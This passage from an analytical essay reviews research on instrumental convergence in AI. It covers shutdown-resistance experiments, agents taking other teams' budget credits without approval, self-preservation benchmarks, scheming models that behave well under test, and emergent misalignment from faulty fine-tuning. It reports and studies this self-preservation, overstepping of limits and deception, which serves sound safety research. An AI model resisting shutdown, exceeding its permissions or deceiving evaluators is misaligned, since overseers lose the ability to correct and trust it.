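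The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, but this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models mostly followed the same pattern, although Llama 3's incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

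The researchers also trained small models of their own to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical valley. The valley had four dimensions and curved 50 times as sharply in some directions as in others. The models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned from 20,000 example descents to predict the next step as a string of digits. The researchers then ran them from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps each.

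Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. These models always chose the most probable next digit, so their results varied only with their starting points, whereas the variance in the other experiments had a different source.

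In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They make an exception for reward misspecification, in which developers train a model on the wrong objective. Greater ability would then reduce the variance but leave the wrong objective in place, so bias could come to dominate. They did not test this, because they chose tasks in which the reward matched the intention.

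### What the critics disputed

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that the measure used in *The Hot Mess of AI* has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, because a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper's revised abstract replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

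The critique also describes a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it might succeed at almost anything, including something people don't want. One of the researchers answered that this would still be a better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary between copies and over time. This is true only if the wrong goal shows up as error in the tests. A scheming model that behaved well whenever people tested it would show only ordinary mistakes, so it would seem inconsistent and harmless. The researcher replied that schemers count as bias, since they consistently produce an outcome nobody wants. But the tests can't record that outcome until the schemer produces it.

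Another critic questioned whether the researchers had separated the effect of long reasoning from the effect of difficulty. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long argument could lead to any of them. Longer answers to the same question would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation would be real, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes models less consistent.

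The sharpest disagreement was over model size. The critique points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, larger models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions. A researcher replied that the conclusion depended on how the experiments were weighed, since the survey and the toy optimisers both gave the opposite result. But the toy optimisers are weak support. A small model that gets stuck halfway down the valley has a large bias because it can't go any further, not because it is aiming for the place where it stopped. The rapid fall in bias may therefore measure growing ability rather than goals.

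Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that optimise one fixed thing are a vanishingly small share of all systems that change over time. Their critics replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training routinely produces. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said their point was that every interesting property takes work to produce. Companies are doing much of that work by training models to finish long projects. The researcher answered that this training reduces total error but puts no particular pressure on what share of the remaining error is bias.

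The researchers conceded that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and one apologised for putting the blog post together too hastily. They changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" and added a point about the method's limits to the post. But the revised abstract still suggests that future AI is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

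The study does provide some evidence for that prediction. If a capable model had learned a wrong goal, we would expect it to fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. Inconsistent failures are therefore slight evidence against that explanation, but they are much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do on tasks where its goals and its developers' goals call for different actions.

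### Inconsistent failures and consistent successes

By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The models in the study had at most an hour and 250 messages for each repair. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that the best-known research on longer tasks, by the evaluation group METR, doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. A model that completes half of its two-hour tasks could have one consistent strategy, or could succeed completely on some runs and fail disastrously on others.

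Repeated attempts can help to distinguish systematic failures from random ones. In a test that *Beyond pass@1* cites, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 61 per cent of short retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25 per cent on all eight of its attempts. The second figure would also have been 61 per cent if the model had always succeeded at the same tasks, and about 2 per cent if every attempt at every task had had an independent 61 per cent chance of success. Its failures were therefore partly systematic and partly random.

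*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that newer agents were still inconsistent, and that reliability had improved more slowly than ability. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in different orders.

A hot mess would nevertheless rarely finish long tasks. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake it can't repair at each step of a 200-step task, it will finish about 13 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. An agent that regularly completes such tasks must make very few serious mistakes or correct them as it goes, and it must keep working towards the same result throughout.

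Such an agent could fail in many different ways and still use the same means when it succeeds. Suppose 100 copies of an agent start the same month-long project. Ninety finish it, all after obtaining extra computing power, and the other ten fail in ten different ways. If we score the project as a single test, the agent has an error incoherence of 90 per cent, just like the last model in the table, even though 90 of the 100 copies converged on the same means.

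A system whose goals differ from run to run could still converge on the same intermediate steps. If a fault made each copy adopt a different goal at the start and pursue it competently, the final results would vary widely, and much of the error would count as variance. But the copies might all begin by gathering resources, and a measure based on final results would not capture that shared behavior.

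Instrumental convergence would fail if an agent's goals changed too quickly for it to gain anything. But such an agent would also be bad at tasks that take a day, so companies that want agents for those tasks have good reason to train this fault out.

Developers have less reason to give a model aims that outlast its tasks. Heylighen argues that language models take their goals from their users and have none of their own. Such a model could work steadily towards one person's goal today and an unrelated one tomorrow. This is a more plausible way for a capable system to lack a stable goal than constant confusion. Resources and continued operation would be useful to the model only for its current task. A coding job might call for an extra hour of computing time, while running a company could require much more.

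## What trained models show

A model that takes its goals from its users is convenient for testing instrumental convergence, because researchers can give it many different goals and see whether it uses the same means for all of them. Suppose they gave a model a hundred unrelated tasks, and it tried to avoid being switched off during every one. That would look like convergence, but there are at least three other ways to get the same result:

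- **Copying.** The model learned from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that fight to survive, and it behaves as they do.
- **Prompting.** The test hints that the model should resist, or leaves it unsure what its users want.
- **Direct reward.** Training rewarded the behaviour itself, so the model repeats it whether or not it helps with the task.

Researchers can easily train a model to copy a goal from its training data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on short answers in which it treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The model then argued for its own continuation in longer conversations, including one in which it played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The training answers had mentioned unfinished work and lost context, which sound like instrumental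 reasons, but the model had learned these reasons along with the behaviour. Models may also copy goals without anyone intending it. University of California researchers saw models act to keep *other* models running and, according to Fortune (2026), suggested that the models were following patterns in human data.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing whether a means is useful and keeping everything else the same. A model that resists shutdown only because it has work to finish should stop resisting once the work is done, while a model that imitates stories about frightened robots has no such reason to stop. Even if the resistance stopped, that would show only that the model uses means to an end. The convergence thesis also requires different *final* goals, and a model that only wants to do what its users ask has the same final goal in all hundred tasks.

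### Instrumental reasoning at different stages of training

InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios based on the convergence thesis. Yufei He and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its six categories include avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. The tested model describes what it would do, and a second model judges the answer. Comparing finished models can't fully settle whether reinforcement learning has this effect, because models that differ in how much of it they received usually differ in size and training data too.

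Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, got around this by testing 16 checkpoints, or saved copies, of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers had released them from three phases of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a maths or coding problem. GPT-4o scored each answer to InstrumentalEval from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers.

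| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| Preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 69.7% |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6% | 80.3% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

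The number of instrumental answers rose from 19 to 35 and then fell to 9. Ten of the 16 extra answers had appeared by the end of preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the rate was 34.2 per cent at step 175 and 38.2 per cent at step 275, but the later decline is steadier.

Alparslan and colleagues used two statistical tests to compare the final model with the supervised one. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference between the models is statistically significant either way. The share of instrumental answers fell by more than half, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, so the size of the fall depends more on how the answers are scored.

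In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the share of instrumental answers also fell, from 35.5 per cent at an earlier checkpoint to 22.4 per cent at the end of training. The researchers tested only those two checkpoints, so the share may have risen in between.

The judges agreed on an average of 68.75 per cent of the smaller model's answers, but chance could account for much of that agreement. At step 200, they agreed only slightly more often than if each had flagged 46 per cent of the answers at random, which would produce agreement about half the time. Agreement was highest for the final model, but chance agreement is also higher when almost every answer is harmless. Two judges that each flagged 12 per cent at random would agree about 79 per cent of the time.

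Some scenarios also come close to prompting the behaviour they measure. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks about any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". Alparslan and colleagues found that three features of the prompts' wording, including the harmful tone of some, explained only 15 per cent of the variation in scores and did not account for the decline. But in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) showed that a short addition to the prompt can have a large effect. One version of Qwen3-30B gave instrumental answers 81.7 per cent of the time when the addition encouraged it to protect its ability to finish the task, and 2.8 per cent when the addition told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. That gap is more than twice the whole rise and fall in the OLMo-3 study.

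The checkpoint trend is good evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always makes a model sound more power-seeking. It is much weaker evidence for or against the convergence thesis. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, a reward for correct maths gives a model little direct reason to seek resources or preserve itself, so a falling rate is compatible with the thesis. A rising rate would not have confirmed it either, because the model could have been learning to tell a familiar kind of story. The model may also still reason about seeking power but be less likely to write that reasoning down. And the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, so if later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, some answers could have been cut off before they reached a plan.

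Other training can have the opposite effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. The behavior that training rewards may matter more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

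### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told to put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time.

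Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025 in response to Palisade's early results, offers a simpler explanation than a desire to survive. The models had been told to finish the problems, but not clearly told whether this mattered more than shutting down. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions of a similar test. They counted the model as complying only if its very next action triggered the shutdown.

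| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs of each. Some of the original resistance may have come from models treating the test as a puzzle. In a third of the runs in which Gemini did not comply with the first version, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

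One reader replied that unclear instructions and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. The model could have recognised that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, but given priority to an explicit instruction once it had one. One of the researchers accepted that the results fitted a "narrow" kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task. He saw no evidence of a "general" kind, in which training gives a model a tendency to preserve itself regardless of the task. The reader answered that the narrow kind was the original worry, because a model that reasons this way about each task will conclude that it should avoid shutdown during most of them.

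The reader seems right about what the thesis means. The chess robot locked the door only because it had games left to win, and Gemini complied fully after finishing its work, as we would expect if it had resisted for the sake of that work. But the experiment shows that the usefulness claim can hold when the pursuit claim fails. After the researchers clarified the instructions, staying on was just as useful for solving the problems, but the models stopped pursuing it. This is reassuring only where people have thought to give the instruction. The reader doubted that developers could list every harmful means in advance, and expected training on longer tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning.

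Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the models' choices in Schlatter and colleagues' study, and that the most persistent resistance came from one model out of 13. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what models would do if continuing meant causing a catastrophe.

### Making a forbidden shortcut more or less useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) comes closer to an adequate test of the thesis. The benchmark gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can follow the official procedure, which includes requesting more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

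The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. How often they did so depended heavily on whether it was useful:

- When the shortcut was forbidden and the official route worked, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210.
- When the shortcut was permitted and useful, they took it in about 8 per cent of runs. When it was permitted but useless, they took it in about 0.5 per cent.
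- Telling models that success was critical made no difference to the rate, and adding existential stakes made almost none.

These models responded to whether the shortcut worked rather than to how dramatic the stakes were. This is hard to explain as copying alone, because a model imitating dramatic stories would presumably respond to the stakes. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model had tried the official route first.

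The results give less support to the claim that most capable agents will *pursue* such means. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had the same use for the credits, but when the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that evidence of models taking useful shortcuts within a task does not establish that agents with different final goals would converge.

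*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much higher rate from a test in which a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept being shut down or give its work to a replacement. In 6,944 conversations across 142 scenarios, 15 models showed what the researchers called self-preservation 26.4 per cent of the time. The term covered everything from hesitating before complying to preventing the outcome. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same company could also differ sharply, with Claude Haiku 5.5 among the highest and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest.

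Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43 per cent of its self-preservation cases. The researchers counted this as delay, but it might be sensible when an agent has to decide its own fate. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied what was at stake. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, self-preservation blocked the required step in 12 per cent of conversations, down from 24 per cent. Cases in which agents mentioned their own fate became much rarer, but cases in which they mentioned the task did not. That is a problem for a purely instrumental explanation, although a restricted agent may still be able to do some of its work.

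Other comparisons suggest that agents resist removal to protect the work they do. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It showed self-preservation in 10 per cent of conversations, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another pair of scenarios, agents resisted a cost cut that would remove an ordinary tool at least as often as one that would remove the agent. The convergence thesis predicts that agents will protect themselves for the sake of something else. But an agent that protects a tool just as readily may simply object when people discard something useful, with no special tendency to protect itself.

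Agents showed self-preservation most often, in 69 per cent of conversations, when asked to give up access or computing power. This fits Bostrom's list, which includes acquiring resources, but some types of decision had only two scenarios each, so the ranking of types could change with different scenarios.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two widely cited studies of self-preservation and concluded that they could not yet distinguish an instrumental motive from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenarios. Neither study tested whether models gather resources or take precautions long before a threat appears, which the catastrophic version of the thesis requires. In August 2026, METR found that agents involved in a security incident that July seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were being scored.

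### Whether models want the same things

If accidents in training scattered AI systems' final goals, separately built models should have unrelated preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They worked out the utilities that best fitted each model's choices and found that more capable models had utilities more similar to one another. They guess that this is because companies train their models on overlapping text.

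These shared preferences did not clearly favour power. Models had a moderate preference for outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference did not grow or shrink with capability. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. They also disliked the prospect of having their strongest preferences reversed, as the argument for goal preservation would predict. Mazeika and colleagues note, however, that this does not show that present models resist such changes.

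The choices in that study were hypothetical, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to start work on whatever they chose. When models chose which kinds of question to answer, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. All tended to prefer explaining concepts to recommending products. When they chose between professional tasks, such as jobs in property or engineering, the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed almost no agreement.

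The same difference appeared when models had no assigned task. When they were asked to write freely, another model labelled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative". But when they were given a computer and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Similar answers to questions may therefore be poor evidence that models will pursue similar goals when they act.

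Later studies also disagree about how coherent models' preferences are. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models contradicted themselves less when choosing between questions, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. On professional tasks, however, the trend became weak and statistically insignificant after they removed models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' preferences changed sensibly as an option gradually became better or worse. GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, scoring 58.6 per cent to its 74.3 per cent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that six models gave numerical valuations that could not all come from a single set of dollar values.

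A model can also rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al., 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices, but found that using these preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on how well the models worked. An agent that will not work harder for an outcome it prefers has little use for money or power as a means to that outcome.

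The evidence still counts against a wide scatter of goals. Companies train separate models on much of the same text and for similar jobs, and the models' preferences overlap far more than they would by chance. This overlap makes it harder to test whether different goals lead to the same means, because two models that both seek computing power might do so for the same reason. A better test would be to train models to have unrelated long-term goals and then give them all the same opportunities.

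### One kind of misbehaviour or several

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and others called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

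When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone was not responsible. Without that context, the model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would secretly write insecure code. In CoinRun, by contrast, the substitute goal came from the layout of the levels. A language model already contains many descriptions of people, so training it on a small fault can push it towards a whole personality.

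*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. Researchers compared faulty training in four unrelated fields and found that all four drew on the same small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, and that these patterns existed before the faulty training. Suppressing them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never received the faulty training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

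A shared internal cause doesn't make all the resulting models behave alike. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 faulty datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each change in a model's rate of misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a model that deceived people in 20 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

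Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often differed in how they misbehaved. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Averaged across the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18. The differences were smaller among the worst-behaved models, perhaps because they had little room to differ.

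On average, deception increased in every model, and it was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. But susceptibility varied widely, from an average score of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached less of the Qwen model because of its unusual design. They also trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the same fault varies between training runs.

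Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from faulty training was broad but uneven. A model's internal response to a question before that training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. This suggests that accidents push models towards a limited range of misbehaviour that earlier training had made available, and that the details depend on the model and the fault.

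That is a kind of convergence, but it may not be instrumental. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful things. A model that has adopted a villain's personality may seek control because villains in its training text do, even when control would achieve nothing. Comparing useful and useless shortcuts, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, could help show whether such a model seeks power as a means to something else or is only imitating a villain.
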